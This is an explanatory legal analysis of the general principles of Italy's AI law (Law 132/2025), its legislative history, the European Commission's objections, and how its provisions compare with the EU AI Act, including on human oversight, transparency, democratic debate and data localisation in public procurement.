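# The general principles of Italy's AI law (Law 132/2025) and their relation to the EU AI Act

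## From the 2024 bill to the 2025 law

Parliament gave final approval to Law 132/2025, Italy's national law on artificial intelligence, on 17 September 2025. The law is dated 23 September and came into force on 10 October. Italy was the first EU member state to pass a general law on AI. The first six of the law's 28 articles set out the principles of people-centred AI, human oversight, transparency, non-discrimination, cybersecurity and protection of democratic debate. They also state a preference for keeping public data in Italy and exempt national security and defence. The other articles cover fields such as health care, work and the courts, name the national authorities, and give the government powers to legislate further.

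By then the EU had its own AI law, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, known as the AI Act, which binds companies and public bodies throughout the EU, including Italy. Two short clauses tie the Italian law to the AI Act and largely determine how much the six Italian articles can add to it. The bill that the government approved in April 2024 did not contain either clause in its present form.

### Why an EU regulation needs no national law

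The EU legislates mainly through directives and regulations. A directive sets a result, and each member state then passes its own law to achieve it. A regulation applies directly in every member state, under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The AI Act is a regulation, so a software company in Milan must meet its obligations under the Act from the dates the Act sets, whatever the Italian Parliament does.

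This also restricts what a national parliament may write. In 1973 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Italy for copying the text of European regulations into national measures, because the copying left people unsure what kind of rules they faced and when those rules took effect. According to Burelli (2026), in *Principi e finalità della legge italiana*, the Court has since required that such measures not obstruct the direct application of the regulation or disguise its European origin, and that they exercise only the discretion the regulation leaves to the states. The European origin matters in practice because someone who knows that a right comes from EU law can invoke it against a conflicting national statute.

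### What the AI Act contains

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. Article 5 bans some practices, including subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, social scoring and, with exceptions, real-time facial recognition by police in public places.

Much of the Act deals with high-risk systems, the tier below banned practices. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products that EU law already regulates, or if it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, migration and justice. The provider, who develops the system and puts it on the market, must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer, who uses the system professionally, has fewer duties, though some deployers must also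 assess the effects on fundamental rights before using it.

Article 50 adds transparency duties that also apply to systems outside the high-risk category. Providers must make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system and that AI-generated content can be detected as such, and deployers must disclose deepfakes. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. Their providers must, for example, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.

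The AI Act leaves each member state to designate supervisory authorities, set penalties within the framework of Article 99, and set up a "sandbox" in which companies can test systems under supervision. Italy chose two existing government agencies as its authorities, the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) and the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN).

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 but applies in stages. The bans took effect on 2 February 2025 and the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2025. Under the original timetable, most of the remaining rules would apply from 2 August 2026, and the high-risk rules for regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. Burelli calls the Italian law well ahead of schedule because it was in force before the central part of the AI Act had begun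 to apply.

### From cabinet to final vote

The Italian cabinet approved the bill, which was meant to accompany the EU AI Act, on 23 April 2024, before the Act was final. The European Parliament had voted for the Act in March, but the Council, where the member states' governments sit, did not approve it until 21 May, the day after Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni and Justice Minister Carlo Nordio presented the bill to the Senate. The EU published the Act on 12 July.

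The bill's first six articles already covered their present subjects: purpose, definitions, general principles, information and personal data, economic development, and security and defence. The Senate's committees changed their content considerably. Servizio Studi del Senato e della Camera's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), a dossier by Parliament's research staff, records that the government's Article 3 called for respect for human autonomy and decision-making power, and that the committees added a requirement for human oversight and intervention. The committees also limited the article's references to models to general-purpose ones, and added protection for the powers of regional and local institutions.

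The committees reported their text on 19 March 2025 and the full Senate passed it the next day. The Chamber of Deputies then made its own changes, which can be followed in Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), a print that sets the two chambers' versions side by side:

- In Article 3(4), the Chamber added that the use of AI must not harm the freedom of democratic debate through unlawful interference, whoever causes it.
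- In Article 4(4), it extended the parental consent that children under 14 need for access to AI to the processing of their personal data, and tied the rule to EU and Italian data protection law.
- In Article 5(1)(a), it added robotics and support for small businesses to the economic aims.
- From Article 6, it deleted a rule on locating public-sector AI systems on servers in Italy.

The Chamber approved the amended bill on 25 June 2025 by 136 votes to 94, with 5 abstentions. The opposition Democratic Party voted against it. Its parliamentary group complained in *DDL sull'intelligenza artificiale* (Deputati PD, 2025) that the bill provided no new money or protection for workers. The group did not object to the aim of human-centred AI, which it described as common ground in Italian politics.

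Both houses of the Italian Parliament must pass the same text, so the bill went back to the Senate. Senato della Repubblica's *Resoconto stenografico* (2025) records the final approval on 17 September. Any further amendment would have sent the bill back to the Chamber, so the law keeps the June 2025 wording.

### The Commission's detailed opinion

While the bill was in the Senate, the European Commission objected to parts of it. Directive (EU) 2015/1535 obliges member states to send the Commission their draft technical rules, including those on online services, and to wait three months before adopting them. If the Commission thinks a draft may breach EU law, it replies with a detailed opinion. This is a formal warning, not a veto, but a state that ignores it risks infringement proceedings before the Court of Justice.

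According to Agrati's *Dopo il Senato, anche la Camera approva, con ulteriori modifiche* (2025), Italy notified the Commission of the bill on 2 August 2024. The Commission answered with its opinion C(2024) 7814. The date of 4 November for the opinion is better supported than the 5 November given in *AI Legislation*, a commentary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. Agrati and Camilla Burelli, a scholar of EU law at the University of Milan, both give 4 November, and Burelli worked from the parliamentary record of the following week. Three months from 2 August also ended on a Saturday, and 4 November was the following Monday.

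Accounts of the opinion's contents differ more seriously. According to Burelli (2025), in *Ancora sul "ddl intelligenza artificiale"*, the opinion concerned two provisions. One was Article 5(1)(d), on preferring suppliers that keep public bodies' data in Italy. The other was Article 23, which required broadcasters and streaming services to mark AI-generated content with "IA" (Italian for AI) at the beginning and end. It also required video platforms to let users flag such content.

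Hogan Lovells reports a much longer list of requests:

- The bill should refer explicitly to the AI Act and use the EU definitions instead of its own.
- The term "critical data" in Article 5 should cover only matters of national security.
- Patients should have a right to know that AI is in use, without the further information on its benefits and decision logic that the bill promised them.
- The limits on AI in the professions should go where the system is not high-risk, and courts should be able to use AI so long as fundamental rights are safe.
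- The national authorities should be independent.
- The labelling rules duplicated the AI Act and went further than it, and the government's powers on penalties should fit Article 99.

A second firm's paper, ADVANT Nctm's *Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2025), supports this wider account. It lists Commission objections to the definitions, to the burdens on the professions, courts and health care, and to the status of AgID and ACN as government bodies. Most likely, the formal warning covered only the technical rules in Articles 5 and 23, and the same document included comments of less legal weight on the rest. The directive allows the Commission to send both. If so, Burelli's statement that the opinion did not address the definitions would be right about the warning but not about the whole document.

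Burelli's own criticisms overlap with what the firms report. She argued that the labelling rules in Article 23 conflicted with Article 50 of the AI Act, which already requires providers to make artificial content detectable. She also raised four objections that she did not attribute to the Commission. She thought the definition of "AI models" was too broad, and the duty to inform patients more burdensome than either the AI Act or EU data protection law required. She objected to the limits on AI in court because they covered every system, while Annex III treats as high-risk only those that help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. She also objected to the government's power to regulate unlawful uses of AI comprehensively, since in her view the Act left Italy to set only the penalties. She concluded that even if all of this were corrected, the parts of the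 bill she had examined would be superfluous.

The Senate acted on much of the Commission's list. It deleted Article 23, softened Article 5(1)(d), narrowed patients' right to only being told that AI is in use, and loosened the wording on professions and courts. ADVANT Nctm, writing the day after the Senate vote, found that only the point on definitions had been resolved. That assessment is too harsh on health care, where the new text does what the Commission wanted, but it is right about the authorities, because AgID and ACN kept their roles.

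### Three changes of wording

The most important changes for the principles are in Articles 1, 2 and 3. All three were in the text the Senate passed on 20 March 2025, and the Chamber did not change them.

| Provision | Government's bill, April 2024 | Law 132/2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 1(2) | The law follows "European Union law" | The law follows the AI Act, cited by number |
| Article 2, "AI system" | Full definition, in the same words as the AI Act | Cross-reference to Article 3(1) of the AI Act |
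| Article 2, "AI models" | The bill's own definition | Cross-reference to Article 3(63) of the AI Act |
| Article 2, other terms | No rule | The AI Act's definitions apply |
| Article 3(5) | No such clause | No new obligations beyond the AI Act |

Senators Rosa and Minasi, the two rapporteurs who steered the bill through committee, proposed the change to Article 1(2). Their draft amendments of March 2025, *Bozza Em.ti Relatori Ddl IA AS 1146* (2025), replace the words "European Union law" with the number and date of the AI Act. Their stated reason was that the EU had published the Act after the cabinet approved the bill. They did not mention the Commission, although it had asked for an explicit reference four months earlier.

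The first request to change the definitions came from inside the Senate. On 2 July 2024 its constitutional affairs committee suggested aligning the definition of "AI models" with Article 3(63) of the AI Act, as Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e delega al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025) shows. The Commission's opinion followed in November and added pressure for a change that senators had already proposed. The committees replaced the two definitions before the March vote. On 12 March the rapporteurs tabled amendment 2.1000, printed in the committee record *Mercoledì 12 marzo 2025* (2025). The amendment refers to the AI Act for any term that the Italian law does not define.

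The bill's definition of "AI system" matched the European text, a kind of copying the Court of Justice condemned in 1973. Its definition of "AI models" differed from the European one. It covered models that find recurring structures in collections of data and can perform a wide range of tasks, but it lacked the AI Act's requirement of "significant generality" and its exception for models used in research or prototyping before they reach the market. The cross-reference to the AI Act corrects this but leaves a smaller problem. Article 3(63) defines only general-purpose models, so where the Italian law uses just "AI models", the term now seems to mean general-purpose ones. Burelli (2026), in *Le definizioni nella legge italiana*, points out that the law uses both expressions without explaining the difference.

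The law keeps one definition from the 2024 bill, that of "data" as any digital representation of acts, facts or information, and any collection of these. Burelli criticises this as a new national notion that fits poorly with the AI Act's specialised categories, such as training data and input data. The Servizio Studi del Senato e della Camera traced the wording to the EU's Data Governance Act of 2022, so the notion is less new than she suggests, but her concern about a mismatch with the AI Act still holds.

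The origin of Article 3(5) is less clear. The same dossier shows that it entered the bill during the Senate committee stage, at first as paragraph 4-bis, but does not name the proposer. Neither law firm lists such a clause among the Commission's requests. The clause was in the bill before the bill reached the Chamber, so it cannot have originated in the amendment against obligations beyond those set at European level that the Democratic Party's deputies later counted among their successes.

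The two linking clauses have different functions. Article 1(2), the conforming-interpretation clause, requires the law's provisions to be "interpreted and applied in conformity with Regulation (EU) 2024/1689". If a provision could have two meanings, a court or authority must choose the one that agrees with the AI Act. Burelli notes that the reference is dynamic, so later amendments to the Act and Court of Justice rulings on it also affect how the Italian law is interpreted. Although the clause names only one regulation, Italy remains bound by the rest of EU law, which takes precedence over national law with or without such a clause.

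Article 3(5), the no-new-obligations clause, states that the law "does not produce new obligations" beyond those in the AI Act for AI systems and general-purpose AI models. Read literally, this means that a provider whose system complies with the AI Act has no further obligations for that system under Law 132/2025, even if the surrounding principles seem to require more. The clause does not affect duties under other laws, such as data protection law, and lawyers disagree about how far it cancels the duties that Law 132/2025 itself appears to create.

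## The principles in force since October 2025, compared with the AI Act

Most of the principles in Articles 1, 3 and 4 of the Italian law have a counterpart in the AI Act. They differ mainly in scope, because the AI Act mostly limits its detailed duties to high-risk systems, while the Italian principles do not distinguish systems by risk. The Italian law also covers matters the AI Act barely addresses, such as regional powers and children's access to AI.

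Article 1(1) of Law 132/2025, as the Italian Senate finally approved it, promotes "correct, transparent and responsible" use of AI with people at its centre. It also guarantees monitoring of AI's economic and social risks and of its impact on fundamental rights. The people-centred aim repeats Article 1 of the AI Act, which promotes "human-centric and trustworthy" AI alongside a well-functioning EU market. Neither article defines what it means for AI to be human-centric.

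### The 2019 ethics guidelines

The principles in Article 3 go back to the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an independent expert group appointed by the European Commission published in April 2019. The Italian government acknowledged the debt in its explanatory report on the bill, according to Anrò (2026), in *I principi generali della legge italiana sull'IA*, a commentary on the article. The experts started from four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. From these they derived seven requirements:

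- human control over AI, with people free to make their own decisions
- reliable and secure technology
- respect for privacy and careful handling of data
- transparency
- fair treatment of everyone, without discrimination
- benefit to society and the environment
- accountability

Article 3(3) repeats autonomy and prevention of harm almost word for word, and splits explicability into several related terms. Most of the seven requirements reappear in Article 3, but accountability does not. Cano Abadía (2019) describes it as covering audits, risk management and access to redress. The closest term in the Italian principles is "responsible" in Article 1(1).

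The AI Act mentions the guidelines only in its recitals, which explain the law's reasons without creating duties. Recital 27 lists the seven requirements and calls them non-binding. Under Recital 7, the rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account. Italy's law puts the same ideas in its articles. In Anrò's view, this means they become, "or aspire to become", legal standards for judging what companies and public bodies do with AI. Lawyers disagree about whether they bind anyone.

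She is more critical of the drafting. Article 3(1) requires respect for the Constitution and EU law, which everyone working with AI in Italy must already respect. It then lists nine further principles, largely ethical in origin, in no clear order.

### Does "general-purpose" limit systems as well as models?

Article 3(1) applies to the research, development and use of "sistemi e modelli di intelligenza artificiale per finalità generali". The last three words, which mean "general-purpose", can describe either the models alone or both the systems and the models. If they describe both, the principles cover a general chatbot but not a program that only ranks job applications, even though the AI Act treats recruitment software as high-risk.

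Anrò applies "general-purpose" to both systems and models. A March 2025 research dossier from the Italian Senate applies it only to models, and this reading fits the law better. Article 3(5) refers separately to obligations "for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models", so the limit there cannot extend to systems. Articles 1(1), 3(4) and 3(7) refer to AI systems without any limit. The AI Act also defines a "general-purpose AI system" in Article 3(66), which the Italian drafters could have cited if they had wanted to restrict the principles to such systems.

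The table compares the principles on the assumption that they cover all AI systems.

| Italian provision | Nearest AI Act provision | Effect of the Italian text |
|---|---|---|
| 1(1): people-centred AI | Article 1 | Repeats it |
| 3(3): human autonomy and oversight | Article 14 (high-risk) | Widens it to all systems, with less detail |
| 3(1), 3(3): transparency, explainability, "conoscibilità" | Articles 13, 50 and 86 | Widens them |
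| 3(2): quality of data and processes | Article 10 (high-risk) | Widens it, including to general-purpose models |
| 3(1): non-discrimination, equality of the sexes | Article 10 (high-risk) | Widens it, but overlaps with existing equality law |
| 3(4): democratic life and debate | Article 5(1)(a); Annex III, point 8(b) | Mostly covers something else |
| 3(6): cybersecurity | Articles 15 and 55 | Widens them |
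| 3(7): access for people with disabilities | Articles 16 and 50(5) | Widens them |
| 4(1): news and media pluralism | Article 50(4) | Covers something else |
| 4(2), 4(3): personal data | None; EU data protection law applies | Largely repeats data protection law |
| 4(4): parental consent under 14 | None | Adds a rule on access |

### Human autonomy and oversight

Article 3(3) requires the development and application of AI to respect "human autonomy and decision-making power" and ensure human oversight and intervention. Article 14 of the AI Act makes human oversight a design requirement for high-risk systems. The provider must build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system safely. They must also be able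 to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must normally confirm a match before the deployer acts on it.

The Italian text covers many more systems but contains none of this detail. Read literally, it requires human oversight of a spam filter. Article 3(1) also lists proportionality among the principles, so on a sensible reading a spam filter would need little more than a way to recover wrongly blocked messages.

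Article 3 requires that people keep oversight and the ability to intervene, which is compatible with letting software make routine decisions. It does not contain the "general prohibition on the delegation of decision-making to automated processes" that the law firm Cleary Gottlieb attributes to it in *Italy Adopts the First National AI Law in Europe* (2025). Stricter rules appear in the articles on particular sectors, such as Article 7(5), which always leaves medical decisions to doctors.

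Prevention of harm, also in Article 3(3), has no single equivalent in the AI Act. The Act's risk-management duties for high-risk systems come closest. Anrò connects the principle to the right to physical and mental integrity in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The 2019 guidelines call for particular care where one side has more power or information, as between employers and employees.

### Transparency, explainability and "conoscibilità"

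Article 3(3) requires transparency, explainability and "conoscibilità", which literally means "knowability". The law defines none of the three and does not name the people entitled to the information.

The AI Act is more specific about who must disclose what to whom. Under Article 13, the provider of a high-risk system must give deployers instructions that cover its purpose, accuracy, limits and known risks. Article 50 protects the public more directly by requiring notices about chatbots, deepfakes and emotion recognition. According to the European Commission, it applies from 2 August 2026. Article 86, as adopted in 2024, gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses certain high-risk systems as the basis for a decision that seriously affects them.

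The Italian principle is wider because it covers every system, and it is stricter in one respect. Under the 2019 guidelines, AI decisions should be explained "as far as possible", and Article 13 requires information that helps explain a system's output only "where applicable". Article 3(3) of the Italian law has no such qualification. This is a problem for developers of large neural networks, who often cannot fully explain a particular output. Anrò argues that where an explanation falls short, developers should still keep the system traceable and open to checks, and be frank about what it can do.

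The origin of "conoscibilità" is uncertain, but Italian administrative courts used the concept before Parliament did. In 2019 the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, ruled on software that had assigned state-school teachers to posts. It held that the people affected, and the courts, must be able to know the rule such an algorithm applies. That case law best fits Article 14(2) of the Italian law, which, as Cleary Gottlieb notes, requires public bodies to make the workings of their AI systems knowable and traceable.

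The link to Article 3(3) is weaker. Anrò explains "conoscibilità" as part of the guidelines' principle of explicability and cites no judgment. The parliamentary dossier does not mention the courts either. It shows that the government's bill paired "conoscibilità" with explainability before the Senate committees added transparency. The rulings also concerned public authorities, whereas Article 3(3) covers private companies too. The drafters may well have used a familiar word from administrative law for an idea from the guidelines, but neither text proves it.

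Article 50(6) of the AI Act preserves other transparency duties that national law places on deployers, such as hospitals and employers, but makes no similar allowance for providers. The no-new-obligations clause in Italy's law may prevent Italy from imposing such duties on deployers through Article 3 of that law.

### Data quality, equality and access

Article 3(2) requires the data and processes used to develop an AI system to be correct, reliable, secure, appropriate, transparent and of good quality, in proportion to the sector in which it is used. Article 10 of the AI Act has similar aims but is much more specific and applies only to high-risk systems. The training, validation and test data for these systems must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers must document where the data came from, look for gaps and check for biases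 that could lead to unlawful discrimination.

The Italian provision also covers general-purpose models. The AI Act requires providers of these models to document their training data and publish a summary of it, but sets no quality standard for the data. It is unclear how a company would show that it had met the Italian standard, because Article 3(2) requires the quality of data to be guaranteed and monitored but does not specify who must do this or how quality should be measured.

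Article 3(1) lists non-discrimination and equality of the sexes separately, although Anrò regards equality of the sexes as following from non-discrimination. Both principles apply to the use of any AI system as well as to its design. The practical gain is smaller than this scope suggests, because an employer who rejects women on the basis of an algorithm's output already breaks Italian and EU equality law, whatever the system's risk category. Article 10 of the AI Act adds a duty, absent from equality law, to look for bias before the system reaches the market.

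The list also includes accuracy and sustainability. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy and obliges providers to declare it in the instructions. The Italian law extends the principle to all systems without setting a measure or requiring a declaration. On sustainability, the 2019 guidelines suggest examining the energy used in training and choosing less harmful options, but Article 3 does not make this a rule. *Italian Law No. 132/2025 as the First National Implementation Act* (Bokszczanin-Gołaś, 2026) counts environmental impact among the important issues that the Italian law fails to address. That is a fair criticism of the law's operative rules, though the law does include sustainability as a principle.

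Article 3(7) guarantees people with disabilities "full access" to AI systems and their functions, on an equal basis and in line with the 2006 UN disability convention. Under Article 16 of the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must meet EU accessibility requirements, and Article 50(5) extends those requirements to notices about chatbots and deepfakes. The Italian guarantee has no such limits, so taken literally, it would entitle a blind person to a usable version of any AI product on sale in Italy. But it does not specify who must provide that access, set a technical standard or allow for cost.

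### Democratic debate

Article 3(4) departs furthest from the AI Act. Under it, the use of AI systems must not harm:

- the democratic method in institutional and political life;
- the powers of regional and local institutions, based on autonomy and subsidiarity (the principle that decisions belong at the lowest suitable level);
- the freedom of democratic debate, through unlawful interference "by anyone".

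The paragraph adds that it protects State sovereignty and citizens' fundamental rights.

The phrase "democratic method" comes from Article 49 of the Italian Constitution, which covers citizens' right to form political parties and take part in national politics. Anrò notes that the government's explanatory report refers to that article. Neither chamber changed this part of the bill, though both added to the rest of the paragraph.

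The AI Act has no rule on how AI affects the division of powers within a member state, and EU law generally leaves that division to the states. The Italian rule, Article 3(4), might matter in health care. The regions run most of the public health service, but Article 10 of the Italian law creates a national AI platform to advise doctors and other health workers. AGENAS, the national agency for regional health services, runs the platform and needs the regions' agreement before it specifies the services on offer. If a national system like this began to determine how regions organised care, they could cite Article 3(4) to argue against it.

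The AI Act addresses elections through a ban and a high-risk category. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, but only if this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. That condition makes the ban hard to apply to political persuasion, where harm to any one voter may be impossible to show. Point 8(b) of Annex III classifies systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence an election, a referendum or the way people vote. It excludes tools whose output voters never see, such as software for organising a campaign. The high-risk systems remain legal, but their providers will have to meet the high-risk requirements from December 2027.

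Whether a system that can influence voters is high-risk depends largely on the word "intended". The Commission published draft guidelines on the high-risk categories in 2026. According to *Intentionality Unlocked*, an analysis by the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), the draft would treat systems that target political adverts, chatbots built to win support for a candidate and apps that recommend a party to voters as high-risk. It would not include a social media feed that also recommends political posts, even though it accepts that such a feed can influence opinions. EPD argues that the rules remain unclear for general-purpose chatbots, which could become high-risk if they lack safeguards against giving voting advice.

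The Italian principle depends on effects, so it does not matter whether the developer meant to influence a vote. It also covers more sources of interference, because the words "by anyone" include domestic parties, companies and officials, while Recital 62 of the AI Act gives "undue external interference with the right to vote" as a reason for listing election systems. But the Italian principle protects debate only from "unlawful" interference, and Article 3(4) does not define what is unlawful, so a court must look to other law for the definition.

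Article 26 of the Italian law supplies part of the answer by amending the Criminal Code. According to Cleary Gottlieb, three of its changes are relevant:

- **Political rights.** Article 294 of the Code already punished anyone who uses deception to prevent another person from exercising a political right. The penalty is now higher if the deception involves AI.
- **Deepfakes.** A new Article 612-quater punishes the spreading of AI-falsified images, video or audio without consent, if the material is likely to mislead and causes unjust harm. The penalty is one to five years in prison.
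- **Other crimes.** The penalty for any offence can rise by up to a third if AI served as an insidious means, hindered defence against the crime or made its consequences worse.

Using a cloned voice to phone voters with a false polling date could fall under Article 294. A fake video of a candidate taking a bribe could fall under the new deepfake offence. Prosecutors would usually need a complaint from the candidate, but not if the victim is a public official targeted in connection with official duties. These offences give the democratic principle force that it lacks on its own, because they set penalties for people who misuse AI.

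But they leave large gaps. The deepfake offence does not cover text, so it would not apply to a network of fake accounts posting AI-written comments. It also requires harm to a person, so a fabricated video of a riot that shows no real individual would probably not qualify. Article 50 of the AI Act partly fills these gaps by requiring deployers to disclose deepfakes and certain AI-written texts on matters of public interest, even if no one is harmed.

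### Cybersecurity

Article 3(6) calls cybersecurity an "essential precondition" for the rights and principles in the rest of the article. It requires cybersecurity throughout the life cycle of AI systems and general-purpose models, in proportion to the risk, and specific controls against attempts to alter their use, expected behaviour, performance or security settings.

The wording closely follows Recital 76 of the AI Act, which describes resilience against "attempts to alter their use, behaviour, performance or compromise their security properties" and mentions security controls. The Act's corresponding binding duties are narrower. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their life cycle. It names particular attacks, such as data poisoning (corrupting the training data) and adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model fail). Article 55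 requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, whose failures could cause harm across the EU. It also covers their physical infrastructure, which the Italian text does not mention.

Italy therefore extends the principle to systems that are not high-risk and to general-purpose models without systemic risk, which fall outside these duties. Article 15 of the AI Act concerns attacks by "unauthorised third parties", while Italy's Article 3(6) mentions no attacker, so it could also cover tampering by a company's own staff. The Italian text, however, gives companies little help in deciding how much security is enough. The AI Act's rules are more detailed, but Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in both Article 15 and Article 55 and call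 for closer alignment between legal terms and machine-learning research.

Anrò finds Article 3(6) of the Italian law unclear because Article 3(1) already lists "sicurezza", which means both safety and security, as a principle. One way to avoid the overlap is to read Article 3(1) as covering safety in general and Article 3(6) as covering protection against attack, but the law does not draw that distinction.

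### News, personal data and children

Article 4 of the Italian law applies the principles to the media and to personal data. Under Article 4(1), the use of AI in news must not harm media freedom and pluralism, freedom of expression, or the objectivity, completeness, impartiality and fairness of information. The AI Act sets no such standards for journalism. Its Article 50(4) requires disclosure of AI-written text on matters of public interest, but exempts text that has had human review and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. A newspaper could meet the conditions for that exemption and still publish a one-sided article, a problem the Italian principle addresses.

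The rules on personal data mostly restate the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 4(2) requires lawful, fair and transparent processing, compatible with the purpose for which the data were collected. Article 4(3) requires notices in clear and simple language, so that users know the risks and can object to the processing. Cleary Gottlieb advises that companies may have to revise their privacy notices. The reference to objecting could matter more than the rule on language, because the GDPR grants a right to object only in certain situations and Article 4(3) does not repeat those limits.

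Article 4(4) requires parental consent before children under 14 can use AI technologies or have their data processed as a result. From 14 to 17, young people can consent to the data processing themselves if the information about it is easy to find and understand. According to the Senate's dossier, the rule derives from Article 2-quinquies of Italy's Privacy Code, which already sets 14 as the age of consent for data processing by online services. The new rule also covers access to the technology. Because the law does not define "AI technologies", on a literal reading a 13-year-old needs a parent's permission to use a translation app. The AI Act bans systems that exploit children's vulnerability in harmful ways but sets no minimum age for using AI.

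## Data location in public purchasing, and the exclusion of security and defence

Articles 5 and 6 of the Italian law mainly concern the state's own conduct. Article 5(1)(d) lets public bodies favour AI suppliers that keep strategic data in Italy. Article 6 exempts intelligence, defence and some police work from the law. The AI Act has its own exemption for security and defence, but no general rule on which country a public body's AI supplier must store data in. The limits on Article 5(1)(d) therefore come from EU law on the free movement of data and public procurement.

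### The economic aims of Article 5

Article 5(1) gives "the State and the other public authorities" five tasks. Four are broad aims: to promote AI as a way to raise productivity and Italy's "technological sovereignty", to foster an open and competitive AI market, to give companies and researchers easier access to high-quality data, and to encourage joint research. AssoSoftware, speaking for Italian software companies, welcomed the aim on data in *DdL Disposizioni e delega al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2024).

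Article 5 sets no funding or deadline for these aims. In her written evidence to the Chamber of Deputies, *Osservazioni e proposte*, Faini (2025) warned that the bill's general bar on extra public spending could reduce its provisions to declarations of intent. She also asked Parliament to name universities in the aim on joint research, but it did not.

Point (d) concerns the e-procurement platforms on which Italian public bodies publish tenders and receive bids. The authorities must steer these platforms so that buyers can favour certain AI suppliers. The Senate rewrote this preference in March 2025, and the Chamber did not change it.

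| Element | Government's bill, 2024 | Law 132/2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the preference | Buyers favour these suppliers | Buyers "may" favour them |
| Data covered | "Critical" data | "Strategic" data |
| What must be in Italy | Storage and processing | Storage, processing, disaster recovery and business continuity |
| Standards for generative AI | High transparency | High security and transparency |
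| Limits | Competition law, non-discrimination, proportionality | The same |

The changes to the first two elements softened the preference, but the third change made it stricter. A supplier with its main servers in Milan and its backup in Frankfurt could have met the 2024 condition but does not meet the present one. The supplier's nationality makes no difference, so an American cloud company with data centres in Italy can qualify, while an Italian company that hosts its service in Germany cannot.

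### The Commission's objection

The European Commission included Article 5(1)(d) in its detailed opinion of November 2024, but the published accounts of its reasoning are second-hand. Agrati reports that the Commission found the word "critical" too vague and objected that the preference for Italian data centres conflicted with free movement in the EU. However, her source is Burelli, who presented both points as her own analysis. Hogan Lovells mentions only the request to confine "critical data" to national security. The Commission still very probably objected to the preference for Italy, because detailed opinions concern obstacles to free movement.

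Burelli points to three amendments before the Senate, 5.15 to 5.17, that would have solved the problem simply by adding "or of a member state of the European Union" after "national territory". The final text does not contain those words.

In Agrati's view, the word "may" makes it clearer that buyers need not exclude foreign data centres, but the text still allows, and perhaps encourages, them to treat suppliers unequally. She thought infringement proceedings remained possible. Her criticism of the wording is fair, since the Senate kept the distinction between Italy and the other member states. But the same sentence of the law requires buyers to respect non-discrimination and proportionality, so they can follow it without breaking EU law if they use the preference only where security justifies it. Whether security does justify it depends first on which data are "strategic".

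### What counts as strategic data

Neither the Italian law nor the AI Act defines "strategic data". The best guide is the classification that ACN, Italy's cybersecurity agency, applies when public bodies move data and services to the cloud:

- **Strategic:** a breach or failure could harm national security.
- **Critical:** it could harm functions important to society, health, public safety or the country's economic and social well-being.
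- **Ordinary:** it would have neither effect.

On this reading, the Senate greatly narrowed the preference by changing one word. A hospital's patient records, for example, would normally be critical rather than strategic data. The change also matches what the Commission reportedly wanted. Anitec-Assinform, the trade association for Italy's technology companies, told the Chamber in 2025 that critical data were the wider category and called the new wording an acceptable compromise.

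However, the law does not mention ACN's classification, so a buyer could argue for a broader meaning that includes, for example, data of great commercial value. That argument would be hard to defend under EU law, which allows a country to keep data within its borders for security reasons but not to protect local industry.

### EU rules on data location and equal treatment

Regulation (EU) 2018/1807 covers non-personal data, such as readings from a power station. Article 4 prohibits national data localisation requirements unless public security justifies them and they are proportionate. Under Recital 19, a public security justification requires a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to repeal the regulation but move the prohibition into another EU law, the Data Act.

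Article 5(1)(d) could still fall within the prohibition even though it uses the word "may". The regulation's definition of a localisation requirement includes public procurement conditions and consistent administrative practices, even if they only hinder processing in another member state. A standard bonus for Italian data centres in the tender templates of a national purchasing platform would probably qualify, though one buyer's isolated choice might not.

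Article 1(3) of the GDPR prevents member states from restricting the movement of personal data within the EU on data protection grounds. An Italian public buyer therefore cannot prefer a data centre in Milan to one in Frankfurt simply because it considers personal data safer in Italy.

Directive 2014/24/EU also requires public buyers to treat bidders equally and act proportionately. The criteria for choosing a winner must relate to the contract, and the buyer must normally publish their weight in advance. In *Contse* (2005), the Court of Justice applied similar principles to Spanish tenders for breathing equipment in patients' homes. The health authority had given extra points to bidders that already had production plants within 1,000 kilometres of the province or offices in certain towns. The Court held that such criteria breach EU law if they are discriminatory and do not serve a public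 interest in a suitable and proportionate way.

### A worked example: Milan against Frankfurt

Suppose an Italian public body invites bids for an AI system and awards up to 100 points, with 82 for quality, 10 for price and 8 for keeping all data and backups in Italy. The lowest bid receives all 10 price points, and other bids receive proportionally fewer. Two equally reliable companies bid.

| | Milan bidder | Frankfurt bidder |
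|---|---|---|
| Price | €5 million | €4 million |
| Price points (maximum 10) | 8 | 10 |
| Quality points (maximum 82) | 70 | 74 |
| Location points (maximum 8) | 8 | 0 |
| **Total** | **86** | **84** |

The Milan bidder wins by two points. Without the location points, the Frankfurt bidder would win by 84 to 78, with a better system that costs €1 million less.

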